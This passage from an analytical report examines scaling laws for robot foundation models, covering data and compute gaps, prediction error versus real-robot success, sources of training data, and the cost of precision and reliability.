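The robotics company Generalist AI worked with far more data and with many tasks at once. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model that the company pretrained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, recorded with devices they wore or held. To find a scaling law, the company pretrained versions on different amounts of this data, fine-tuned each on the same 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well each one predicted the next movement in recordings it had not seen. The error followed

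L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where L is the prediction error, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and α is the exponent. D_c is a constant that sets the scale, since L equals 1 when D equals D_c. This is the power law from the background section in another notation. It has no floor, so it implies that the error would approach zero with enough data. That cannot be literally true, because two people may button the same shirt in different ways and no amount of data would let a model guess which one a particular recording shows.

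Model size also mattered. A version with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as pretraining continued, while versions with six and seven billion learned more from the data. Generalist AI interpreted this as a sign that models below a certain size cannot absorb large amounts of physical experience.

The company also ran blind tests on real robots, in which evaluators did not know which model was in control. More pretraining led to higher success rates even when the company fine-tuned each model on only 5.6 hours of recordings of the task. The highest success rates, up to 99 percent, required the full pretraining data and more than 550 hours of recordings of the task.

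GEN-1 followed in April 2026, pretrained on half a million hours. Generalist AI reported these success rates, with about one hour of robot data for each task:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0. The data grew far too little for a scaling law to explain these gains. It increased about 1.85-fold between the two models, while the average failure rate fell from 36 percent to 1 percent. Data alone could explain that drop only if the exponent were about 5.8, some 20 times the average that Sartor and Thompson found. Generalist AI also credits more compute, better pretraining methods, reinforcement learning, human guidance and changes to how the model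 runs. GEN-1 is therefore better evidence that new methods can produce large jumps than that robot performance rises steeply with data.

The company chose the three tasks and acknowledges that not every task it tried reached 99 percent. Even so, an hour of robot data per task is much less than the 550 hours behind GEN-0's best results.

### A formula from human video

Nvidia's researchers pretrained a robot model on video of people at work. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, gathered 20,854 hours from head-mounted cameras, and software estimated the position of the wearer's wrists and fingers in each frame. The model learned to predict those hand movements. Zheng and colleagues pretrained it on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and measured its error on 2,000 recordings they had kept aside. The five results fell almost exactly on a straight line against the logarithm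 of the data:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

Here L is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual movement, and ln is the natural logarithm. The paper defines D as the number of hours, but for 20,000 hours the formula would then give 0.024 − 0.003 × 9.90 = −0.0057, and a squared difference cannot be negative. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000.

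Each doubling of the data lowers the error by 0.003 × ln 2, or about 0.0021. With D in thousands of hours, that is 9 percent of the error at 1,000 hours and 14 percent at 20,000. The share of the error removed therefore grows with each doubling, whereas under a power law it would stay constant. However, each doubling takes twice as many hours of data as the one before.

Such a line must eventually flatten, because it would reach zero at about three million hours, and the error cannot fall to zero for the same reason that GEN-0's cannot. Three million hours is only six times what Generalist AI already has. The five points do not show where the line will flatten. A power law with an exponent of 0.157 has the same values at 1,000 and 20,000 hours and stays within 3 percent of the line in between, but at three million hours it would give an error of 0.0069, nearly half the error at 20,000 hours.

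Robot performance improved along with the predictions. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned each version for five tasks on a wheeled humanoid with 22-joint hands, keeping its base and torso still. The tasks included sorting playing cards, unscrewing bottle caps and drawing liquid into a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of pretraining to 0.71 with 20,000, or about 0.095 per doubling of hours. At that rate it would reach its maximum of 1 at roughly 170,000 hours, so it too will have to level off.

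### Success in unfamiliar homes

Failure rates in unfamiliar places are closer to what a buyer would care about. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi measured them in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). It pretrained versions of a five-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, up to 20,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, then trained them all on the same smaller dataset, mostly from robots. The training covered the four test tasks, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, but not the test rooms or objects.

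| Pretraining data | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

From 2,500 hours on, the failure rates fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, close to the average that Sartor and Thompson found. Xiaomi sees no sign of saturation, and the exponent has not dropped, but the gains in percentage points are shrinking. The last doubling of the data cut the failure rate by six points, and the next would cut it by about five. At this exponent, halving the failure rate takes about ten times as much data.

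*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also reports no saturation at 20,000 hours of recordings from nine types of robot. These results matter more than prediction error, but they concern breadth, the ability to cope with new places and objects. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that robot scaling research has mostly pursued breadth, and that a model can have breadth while its movements remain imprecise.

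Xiaomi's success rate also rose with model size, from 61 percent with two billion parameters to 75 percent with five billion and 79 percent with ten billion. Prediction error varied less between model sizes than between amounts of data, and Xiaomi concluded that data was the main limit at this scale. This is compatible with GEN-0's results. A small model may be enough for 20,000 hours of data but not for 270,000, so developers have to increase data and model size together.

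A much larger model can also compensate for scarce data. *ScaleVLA* (2026) connected a vision-language model of 552 billion parameters to a module that produces movements. Larger versions performed better on four simulated benchmarks, and on a real robot the largest inserted a charger more reliably than one with two billion parameters. The large model helped most where robot data was scarce or conditions changed.

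### A law checked against larger models

A scaling law is most convincing when it predicts a result beforehand. Meta's researchers tested theirs this way with world models, which predict what a robot's cameras will show after a given movement. The robot uses the model to search for movements whose predicted outcome matches a picture of the finished task. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models ranging from 22 million to eight billion parameters, fitted four candidate formulas to those up to two billion, and checked which came closest to the errors of the four- and eight-billion-parameter models. The winner was

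L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the training compute, E is a floor, and the other constants come from the fit. It differs from an ordinary power law in that the exponent itself changes with C. Its predictions for the larger models were two to three times closer than those of a power law with a fixed exponent.

The same fit put the error floor on recordings from a real robot arm at about 0.2, and the largest model's error was already within a few percent of it. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the models are close to saturation with their current training method and data. Both can change. The models learned from 6,692 hours of recorded movement, a small fraction of what Generalist AI has, and training them to predict further ahead lowered the floor.

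Meta released these models, so others can check the law. Some of the other results are harder to check. Generalist AI offers GEN-1 to selected partners, and it has a commercial interest in claiming that its models will improve predictably with more data. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells the chips that developers need for scaling. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, but companies choose which tasks and curves to publish, and each result here comes from a single team.

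### When prediction error and success diverge

Developers rely on prediction error because a computer can easily calculate it from recordings, whereas measuring a success rate requires slow, expensive attempts on a real robot. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested whether prediction error could replace success rate. He trained four kinds of model on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of one task, in which a small, low-cost arm puts a green ball in a basket. He compared the errors of 82 trained models with their results in 930 real attempts.

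For every kind of model, more demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate. But the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Between different kinds of model, lower error nearly always went with a lower success rate, and the kind with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

In 96 percent of its attempts, that model never moved the arm. The demonstrations began with a short pause, so the model learned that staying still was often correct. This problem could not show up in the prediction error, because the operator eventually moved in every recording. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 5 to 49 percent, although the prediction error got slightly worse.

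The ranking reversed partly because the models were scored over different lengths of movement. Two of them, however, were scored over the same length. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, yet one succeeded in 38 percent of attempts and the other in 73 percent. Nearly all of the difference came from attempts in which the arm never started. When it did start, the success rates were about the same. The test covered one easy task on one cheap arm, in dimmer light than in the recordings, so the exact figures may not apply to a humanoid.

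Prediction error can also fail to match real performance for more general reasons. It is an average over every moment of a task, but a one-centimeter mistake matters much less while the hand is crossing a table than while it is closing on a handle. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) found that counting only the errors at critical moments tracked real results better than the usual average. Even this measure penalizes a robot that does the job in a valid way no demonstrator used. Lin and colleagues had found that prediction error often failed to match real performance, which is why they ran 15,000 real attempts.

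Zheng and colleagues and Zholus and colleagues both report the opposite, a strong link between prediction error and performance on the robot. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because both teams mostly compared versions of one design trained with different amounts of data or compute, and Cowling's two measures also moved together in that comparison. Prediction error is a reasonable sign that more data or compute is improving a design, but it is a poor guide to which design is better and doesn't show how many failures remain.

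Even within one design, task success can lag behind prediction accuracy and then rise abruptly. In simulation, none of the world models that Zholus and colleagues trained could push an object toward a target until training compute reached about 10^22 operations, although prediction error had been falling smoothly long before that. On a task that required reaching around an obstacle, a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion until the team changed how it trained them.

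### How the laws compare with those for language models

Scaling laws take a similar form for robot models and language models. In both fields returns diminish, a power law usually fits well, and models that are too small stop benefiting from more data. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that a law developed for language models trained repeatedly on the same text also closely predicted the error of a robot model trained repeatedly on the same recordings.

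The evidence for language models covers a much wider range. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), some of their trends span more than seven orders of magnitude, which means a range of more than ten-million-fold. The robot studies are much narrower:

| Study | What increased | Range | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson | Data, in the typical series | 10-fold | Power law |
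| Lin and colleagues | Places and objects | 32-fold | Power law |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hours of human video | 20-fold | Straight line against the logarithm |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Hours of recordings | 8-fold | Power law, calculated from its failure rates |
| Zholus and colleagues | Training compute | About 5,000-fold | Power law with a changing exponent and a floor |

Different curves can look alike over a tenfold range, as the two versions of Nvidia's line show. The exponents also vary widely between tasks, so a developer cannot apply the exponent from a mouse-pad task to laundry.

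*Physical AI* lists three assumptions behind using language-model scaling laws to allocate a training budget: every unit of data is equally informative, compute is the only cost, and a lower error means a better model. All three fit robots poorly. Successive recordings of the same task are so alike that much of a robot data set behaves like repeated data, as Lin and colleagues saw when extra demonstrations stopped helping. Collecting recordings also takes operators, machines and time, which a count of training compute leaves out. Cowling's motionless arm shows that a lower error does not always mean a better model.

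It is also hard to collect data as varied as a robot needs. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *Teach and Grow* that the number of physical conditions multiplies because an object's position, the camera angle, the clutter and the material all interact. Ten positions and ten materials make a hundred combinations, and a robot that has experienced each position and each material separately may not be prepared for all of them.

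Language models have a similar gap between error and usefulness. A larger model's error on text is highly predictable, but its abilities are much harder to predict.

None of these formulas includes time, so none gives a yearly rate of progress. With Xiaomi's exponent of 0.3, a developer that doubled its data every year would halve its failures about every 3.3 years, and one that increased its data tenfold every year would halve them about every year. Generalist AI's data nearly doubled in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1. If that pace and exponent both held, failures would halve about every 18 months. For jobs made up of many such tasks in a row, the length a robot could complete half the time would also double about every 18 months. For language models, the length of METR's software tasks they can complete half the time doubles about every four months.

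## Training data and compute: which one holds robots back

Language-model developers could buy computing power and train on existing text. No similar body of data exists on how hard a hand grips an egg or how a wrist turns a key, so someone has to record each movement, which takes at least as long as the movement itself.

A forecast depends on whether data or compute is scarcer, because a company with enough money can rent more chips fairly quickly, while recording more movement takes people, equipment and new places to record in.

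### The compute gap

Epoch AI compared the training compute of robot manipulation models with that of frontier models, the largest AI models of any kind at the time, using data up to July 2025. It estimated the compute of 26 robot models that developers had tested on real robots, then fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the five largest when they came out. In August 2025, the robot trend was one hundredth of the frontier trend.

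| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | Robot | 6.1 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Helix (Figure) | Robot | 8.8 × 10^22 | 0.02% |
| GR00T N1.5 (Nvidia) | Robot | 5.8 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
| Cosmos-Predict1, fine-tuned on robot data | Robot | 1.4 × 10^24 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Language | 2.1 × 10^26 | 42% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Language | 5.0 × 10^26 | 100% |

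The robot models in the table all date from 2025 and are well below 1 percent. The trend line runs above them partly because it includes two Google systems from 2022 that used the language model PaLM to plan a robot's actions, each with a training compute of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. No later robot model in the data used as much.

Epoch's count is also generous. If a network's parameters affect the robot's movements, Epoch includes all the compute ever used to train them, even if most of it went into learning from text and images. Training for robotics itself uses far less. The most Epoch could identify was about 10^23 FLOP for GR00T N1.5, one five-thousandth of Grok 4's total.

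However, Epoch left out the compute that developers use to generate training data. It also left out models whose compute it could not estimate. One of these is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, whose total would presumably include the compute used to train the underlying Gemini model.

Robot models have grown since then. Koetsier (2026) describes one with 50 billion parameters (*Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*), and Amazon's FAR-1 has 62 billion. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) reports that FAR-1 beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on some visual tasks in Amazon's own tests.

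Parameter counts don't reveal training compute, but we can estimate it for Rho-1, a smaller model with 19 billion parameters that handles text and pictures and can control robots. Reka AI's *Rho-1* (2026) describes the model as trained from scratch, so no earlier model's training has to be added to the total. gen-ai.news' *Reka AI's omni-model Rho-1 handles text, images, video, and robot control* (2026) reports that the company used 320 of Nvidia's H100 chips for roughly three months. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the total cannot be much above 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.5 percent of the compute used to train Grok 4 more than a year earlier.

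### Why developers don't simply use more compute

Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train frontier models, so a lack of money or access to compute is probably not what holds robots back. Epoch concludes that these companies cannot yet use more compute effectively on robots because data is scarce, and possibly because of the hardware. The evidence that data is scarce is mostly the opinion of robotics experts, but a rough calculation also supports it.

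The compute needed to train a language model is approximately

C = 6 · P · T

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is the unit in which a model reads data, about three quarters of an English word. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch's figure.

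If a robot model reads five camera images a second at 250 tokens each, the half million hours of recordings used to train Generalist AI's GEN-1 would come to about 2.3 trillion tokens. One pass through them with a seven-billion-parameter model would take about 10^23 FLOP. A developer could use more compute by repeating the data or enlarging the model, but repetition soon stops helping. By the same calculation, training Amazon's FAR-1 on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, only about 1 percent of Grok 4's training compute.

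Generalist AI reported that in November 2025 its systems could process 6.85 years of recordings, or about 60,000 hours, in one day of training. At that rate, the company's whole collection of 270,000 hours would take four and a half days. The company was adding a little over 10,000 hours a week, so it took nearly six weeks to record what it could process in a day.

A shortage of data therefore leaves a lot of compute unused, which Epoch calls a compute overhang. If good data became plentiful, robot developers could increase training compute a hundredfold with chips that already exist. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025, frontier training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, so a hundredfold increase took language models a little over three years. Robot developers could make the same increase in one or two generations of models.

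It is less clear how much robots would gain. Sartor and Thompson found an exponent of 0.105 for compute, which implies that a hundredfold increase would remove only about 38 percent of failures. The real gain could be much larger, because that exponent comes from a single paper and data would be growing as well, but the overhang alone doesn't guarantee a sudden jump in performance.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

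Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the data shortage in the journal *Science Robotics* in August 2025. He explained the estimate in an interview, The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). Goldberg estimated how much text is on the internet and calculated that one person would need about 100,000 years to read it all. He called the difference between this and the data available to train robots the "100,000-year data gap."

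The size of the 100,000-year estimate is reasonable. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in that time, which is about 876 million hours. Llama 3.1's training text came to nearly 12 trillion words.

Treating an hour of reading as equal to an hour of movement is much harder to defend. Someone reading for an hour takes in about 20,000 tokens, while an hour of camera images contains 4.5 million by the assumptions above. Goldberg's figure is about 1,750 times Generalist AI's half million hours, but Llama 3.1's training text has only about seven times as many tokens as those hours contain. The token count understates the gap because each camera image is nearly identical to the next. The count in hours doesn't measure how much a robot learns from each hour.

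Goldberg's comparison also assumes that robot models start with nothing. Most begin with a model pretrained on text and images, so the recordings mainly have to teach movement. This could make his estimate of 100,000 years' worth of data too high, but Goldberg thinks it is much too low because training robots is much more complex than training language models.

He said that useful humanoids would not arrive within ten years. One of his examples, in September 2025, was that no robot could change a light bulb. By July 2026, a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2 could usually unscrew one, though it failed at most attempts to screw one in.

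His remedy is to use conventional engineering, meaning physics, mathematics and models of the environment, to build robots that do one job well enough to sell. The robots then collect data while they work. Waymo's robotaxis do this, as do the package-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded. Many younger roboticists and most investors believe instead that enough data will make the older methods unnecessary. The two approaches are compatible in principle, since a robot built with conventional methods can record the data that later replaces those methods.

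### Where the hours can come from

Developers have four main sources of real recordings. They also use simulation, which Goldberg considers good for running and acrobatics but not for work with the hands.

| Source | Cost of an hour | Amount so far | How well it matches a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High: an operator, a robot and a prepared scene | About 20,000 hours in public, over 10,000 more at Physical Intelligence | Exact movements of the robot itself |
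| Handheld grippers and gloves | Medium: a person and a fairly cheap device | 500,000 hours at Generalist AI | Precise hand or tool movements, but a human arm behind them |
| First-person video | Low: a camera on someone who may be working anyway | Over 800,000 hours in one collection | Hand positions estimated by software, no forces |
| Robots at work | Low or none, if customers pay for the work | Mostly private | Exact movements, but few kinds of task |

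Teleoperation is slow no matter how much money a company has. Goldberg pointed out that eight hours of work yield just eight hours of data. The yield is often much lower. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists the main public collections. For DROID, 50 people recorded 350 hours over 12 months, or seven hours each. For AgiBot World, 100 robots recorded 2,976 hours, or about 30 hours each.

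Equipment is getting cheaper, but every hour of teleoperation still requires a paid operator. Ma and colleagues put a low-cost teleoperation station at about $20,000, and Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) puts a capable pair of arms at as little as $2,000.

Handheld grippers let people record training data without a robot. A person squeezes a trigger to close the gripper around an object, and a camera on the gripper sees roughly what a camera on the robot's wrist would see. Gloves serve the same purpose for robots with fingers. But a person can reach around a cupboard door in ways the robot's arm cannot, so some recordings show movements the robot cannot copy.

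First-person video is the cheapest source of training data, because people can wear a camera while doing their normal work. For the Egocentric-100K collection, 14,228 factory workers wore head cameras on the job and recorded 100,405 hours, about seven hours each. An even larger collection, HumanNet, contains a million hours of video from the web, over 800,000 of them first-person.

Goldberg doubted that such video could replace robot data, because pictures don't show exact motions and flat images are hard to turn into three-dimensional movement. Software that estimates hand positions deals with part of this problem. EgoScale had already suggested that imprecise estimates could be good enough, because its robots improved steadily with more human video. After training on that video, Zheng and colleagues needed only about 50 hours of specially recorded human data and four hours of robot data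 to connect human movements to the robot's.

### A direct comparison of video and robot data

Ma and colleagues compared the two sources directly. They pretrained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of first-person video from HumanNet and another on 5,000 hours of recordings from many kinds of robot. They then fine-tuned both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations, 100 for each of 15 tasks, and measured how far the models' predicted movements were from the real ones.

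| Pretraining | Error on the 15 fine-tuned tasks | Error on 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours of first-person video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

On familiar tasks, the models pretrained on video and on robot data had nearly equal errors. On new tasks, the video model's error was about 20 percent lower. It kept falling as the video increased from 100 to 5,000 hours, while the error with robot data stayed near 0.025 however much Ma and colleagues added. That was only about 5 percent better than with no such pretraining.

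The likely reason is that the video is more varied. The robots repeated scripted tasks in a limited number of laboratories, whereas the video shows people in homes, workshops, kitchens and the outdoors. People also move faster and pause less. One hundred hours of video contained about 45,000 separate movement sequences, while the same amount of robot data contained about 8,000, so comparing the two hour for hour favors video.

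In tests on a real robot, the model pretrained on video succeeded in 92.5 percent of attempts with familiar objects and 90 percent with unfamiliar ones, compared with 40 percent and 0 percent for a model pretrained on neither video nor robot data. The abstract presents these gains as if they came from a comparison with the model pretrained on robot data, but Ma and colleagues did not report real attempts for that model. The evidence that video is better than robot data therefore rests on prediction error, which can be a poor guide to success. Two of the researchers also built HumanNet, which gives them a reason to hope that video works.

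Even so, the experiment weakens the assumption behind Goldberg's estimate, that developers must fill the gap mostly with teleoperation. A small amount of robot data seems enough to teach a model how a particular body moves, if the model has already seen a wide variety of human activity.

### Data from robots at work

Robots that already do useful work could eventually produce more training data than all the other sources. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 73 million hours a year. Dream Labs points out that cars collected data this way first because, unlike humanoids, they were useful before they had any autonomy. People bought them and drove them every day, which produced data as a by-product.

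Dream Labs hopes to get around this with Dream-1, a model it rents out from $3 an hour. The company says Dream-1 can control two-armed robots it wasn't trained on, without any demonstrations from them. If that works reliably, a new robot could do useful work and start recording training data on its first day.

The number of robots matters less than what they do. Amazon has a million robots and wants to use their experience to train others, as Łysoń (2026) reports in *Amazon ma już milion robotów*. Most carry shelves and carts around warehouses, which teaches a model little about using hands. Package-sorting robots handle objects, but only packages, and Lin and colleagues found that repetition in the same setting soon stops helping.

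### How long it would take to close the gap

In Generalist AI's GEN-0 results, robots were still limited by data in the usual sense. Prediction error was still falling with more data, and the best success rates required all the data the company had. The company's post on GEN-0 has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data," but its results support a narrower claim, that it has enough data to train models of several billion parameters without running out.

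The company also argues that the quality and variety of data matter more than volume. It tested this with eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers and collection methods. On dexterous tasks, the best dataset gave a prediction error about 4 percent lower than the worst, a useful gain but small beside a 1,750-fold gap.

The rate of collection is the stronger part of its case. Generalist AI went from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to 500,000 in April 2026. If this was exponential growth, the doubling time was

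d = 5 months · ln 2 / ln(500,000/270,000) = 5.6 months

Going from 500,000 hours to 876 million takes about 10.8 doublings (log₂ 1,753). At 5.6 months per doubling, the company would get there in five years, in the spring of 2031. At a constant 10,000 hours a week, it would take about 1,700 years.

The same two totals fit both forecasts, a wait of five years and a wait longer than the time since the Roman Empire. Generalist AI added 230,000 hours of data in five months, or about 10,600 hours a week, which is almost exactly the rate it reported at the start of the period. The company said in November that collection was accelerating, but these totals show hardly any acceleration.

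Collections of first-person video give better evidence of exponential growth. Ego4D, the largest research collection in 2022, had 3,670 hours, and HumanNet had more than 800,000 in 2026. That is a doubling about every six months. But part of this growth came from gathering video that already existed, and the web's supply of first-person video will run out.

The fast case would require data collection to become an industry. The last doubling alone would take 438 million hours of recordings in 5.6 months, or about 450,000 people recording 40 hours a week. At $10 per recorded hour, that would cost $4.4 billion. This is less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so the money is available if investors expect robots to earn it back. Collection would cost much less if people recorded their ordinary work, as the factory workers did, but employers and families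 would have to accept cameras on a very large scale.

The recordings would also have to stay varied. If recordings from one home or workplace added nothing new after 100 hours, the last doubling would need more than four million places that nobody had recorded before.

Compute would hold robots back only once they had enough data. At Generalist AI's 2025 speed, one pass through 100,000 years of recordings would take 40 years. Finishing in three months would require about 160 times as much processing capacity, somewhat more than the hundredfold overhang that Epoch found.

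Even that much data might not produce a robot that people could leave unsupervised. After pretraining on 20,000 hours of data, Xiaomi's robots failed in 25 percent of attempts in unfamiliar homes. If the power law behind that result held all the way to 876 million hours, far beyond the range Xiaomi tested, the robots would still fail in about 1 percent of attempts.

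## Precision and reliability: why the last few percent cost the most

A robot that fails in 1 percent of its attempts is still not good enough for many jobs. Suppose a factory robot does a one-minute task for 20 hours a day. It fails about 12 times a day, and if each failure stops the line for five minutes while somebody clears it, the factory loses an hour of production a day. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, it loses about six minutes.

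A stopped production line is one of the milder results of a robot's mistake. Robots can also break what they are holding or hurt somebody, and the damage is often permanent. Rivière and Denain say this is one reason cooking is so hard for robots, because the timing leaves no chance to correct a mistake. Generalist AI acknowledges that some tasks need a higher success rate than the 99 percent GEN-1 reached.

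People tolerate far more failures from language models than from robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, still failed in roughly one attempt in three. A programmer can work with such an agent because a failed attempt usually wastes a few minutes and leaves a copy of the original files intact.

### How errors compound

Most useful jobs take many steps, and a robot has to complete all of them. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, write the chance of success as approximately

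S = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing one step from the state in which the earlier steps leave the robot. If every step has the same chance p, this is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

As with language models' time horizons, cutting a robot's error rate per step tenfold lets it do a job ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

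In practice some steps are much harder than others. If nine steps of a ten-step job each succeed 99 percent of the time and the tenth succeeds half the time, the whole job succeeds in 46 percent of attempts. Perfecting the nine easy steps would raise that only to 50 percent, while improving the hard one to 99 percent would raise it to 90 percent.

Steps also affect each other. One of Su and colleagues' robots opens an earbud case, holds it in one gripper, inserts two earbuds with the other arm and closes the lid. Holding the case at an awkward angle makes both insertions harder, even though no step has failed yet.

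### What precision costs in demonstrations

The hard step in a task is often the one that needs the most precision. *The Curse of Precision* measures how much data that precision takes in three simulated tasks: pushing a square peg into a square hole, stacking one slender block on another, and rolling a ball through a target circle. The team varied each task's difficulty by changing the tolerance, P. For the peg, P is the clearance between peg and hole, which ranged from 4 to 10 millimeters.

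Scripts that knew the exact position of every object produced the demonstrations for the peg and the blocks. The team then trained the same type of model on different numbers of demonstrations and tested each one over hundreds of attempts. At every tolerance, the failures followed a power law,

log(1 − S) = a · log(N) + b

where S is the success rate, N is the number of demonstrations, and a and b are fitted constants. The value of a is negative, and its size is the exponent that sets how fast failures fall. For the peg it was 0.72 at the loosest fit and 0.19 at the tightest. Halving the failures takes 2^(1/0.72), or 2.6 times as much data, in the first case and 2^(1/0.19), or 38 times as much, in the second.

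| Clearance | Exponent | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times | 25 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times | 53 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times | 110 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times | 180,000 times |

According to the formula, a robot trained on 1,000 demonstrations at 4 millimeters would fail almost every time. Reducing failures to one in ten would take about 180 million demonstrations. At ten seconds each, teaching the robot to insert one kind of peg would take about 500,000 hours of demonstrations, as much as Generalist AI's entire collection.

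The last figure in the table depends heavily on the exponent, and would be 100,000 if the exponent were 0.20 instead of 0.19. Either way, no one could collect that much data for a single task.

The second law gives the amount of data needed to reach a chosen success rate:

log(N) = m/(P − c) + n

Here m and n are fitted constants, and c is the tightest tolerance the robot could reach with unlimited data. As P approaches c, the fraction 1/(P − c) grows without bound. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimeters, so the fraction is 0.13 at a clearance of 10 millimeters, 0.61 at 4 and 1.54 at 3. Because the fraction determines the logarithm of N, the data requirement grows faster than exponentially.

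The limit c depends on the robot's equipment and training as well as on the task. It rose to 3.85 millimeters without the robot's wrist camera. It fell to 1.00 millimeter when the team varied only the objects' positions, instead of also varying their sizes and angles.

Changing the demonstrations lowered c to 1.27 millimeters. The original script made two extra alignments at the mouth of the hole before pushing, and it succeeded about 98 percent of the time at a clearance of 5 millimeters. But its demonstrations paired nearly identical images with different movements, so the model could not tell whether to adjust or push. A second script pushed straight in and missed about half the time. The team kept only its successful attempts, and the model learned more from them because they were less ambiguous.

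These laws come from simulation and one learning algorithm, which imitates demonstrations. Because each training run took about 20 hours on a high-end chip, every point on the curves comes from a single run, and an unusually good or bad run could shift an exponent. For the rolling ball, the power law appeared only after the team enlarged the network.

The two formulas also give different totals for a 50 percent success rate at 4 millimeters, with the first implying roughly 50,000 demonstrations and the second roughly 370,000. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its numbers. The 2.35 millimeter figure is not a limit for robots in general, because real robots already plug in Ethernet cables.

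### Practice on real robots

Imitation limits how well a robot can perform, because a model that copies a teleoperator also copies the operator's hesitations, and its training data includes few of the mistakes it will later make. Reinforcement learning lets a robot learn from its own practice. *The Curse of Precision* did not test this approach, but several teams have tried it on real robots since late 2025.

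*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence does it. The team fine-tuned a robot foundation model on demonstrations of a task, then let robots attempt it. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. The team trained a second network on these attempts to estimate how much longer the robot would need to finish. They labeled a movement positive if it brought the finish closer than expected, and negative otherwise. They then retrained the robot model on all the recordings with these labels. In use, they always gave it the positive label, so that it favored the movements that had worked.

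On espresso making and varied laundry, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. In another test, the team tried to remove a single mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot got it right 97 percent of the time. At the exponent Xiaomi's results imply, halving failures by adding pretraining data would have taken about ten times as much data.

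In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) went further on eight narrower tasks, including pouring, unscrewing and folding boxes. They first retrained the model on recordings of the robot's own attempts, then updated it while the robot kept working.

| Stage | Average robot time per task | Average success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 1.8 hours | 45% or 68%, depending on the model |
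| Retraining on recorded attempts | 6.5 hours | 92% |
| Updating during further attempts | 5.6 hours | 100% |

The final models succeeded in all 1,000 test attempts, and one robot made orange juice for shoppers in a mall for seven hours without a failure. But the 1,000 attempts were spread over eight tasks, most with about 100 attempts each. After n successes in a row, a robot's true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, or 3 percent for 100 successes.

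Showing that a robot is 99.9 percent reliable takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At a minute each, that is 50 hours, plus the time someone spends putting everything back, so the last few percent are slow to measure as well as to achieve.

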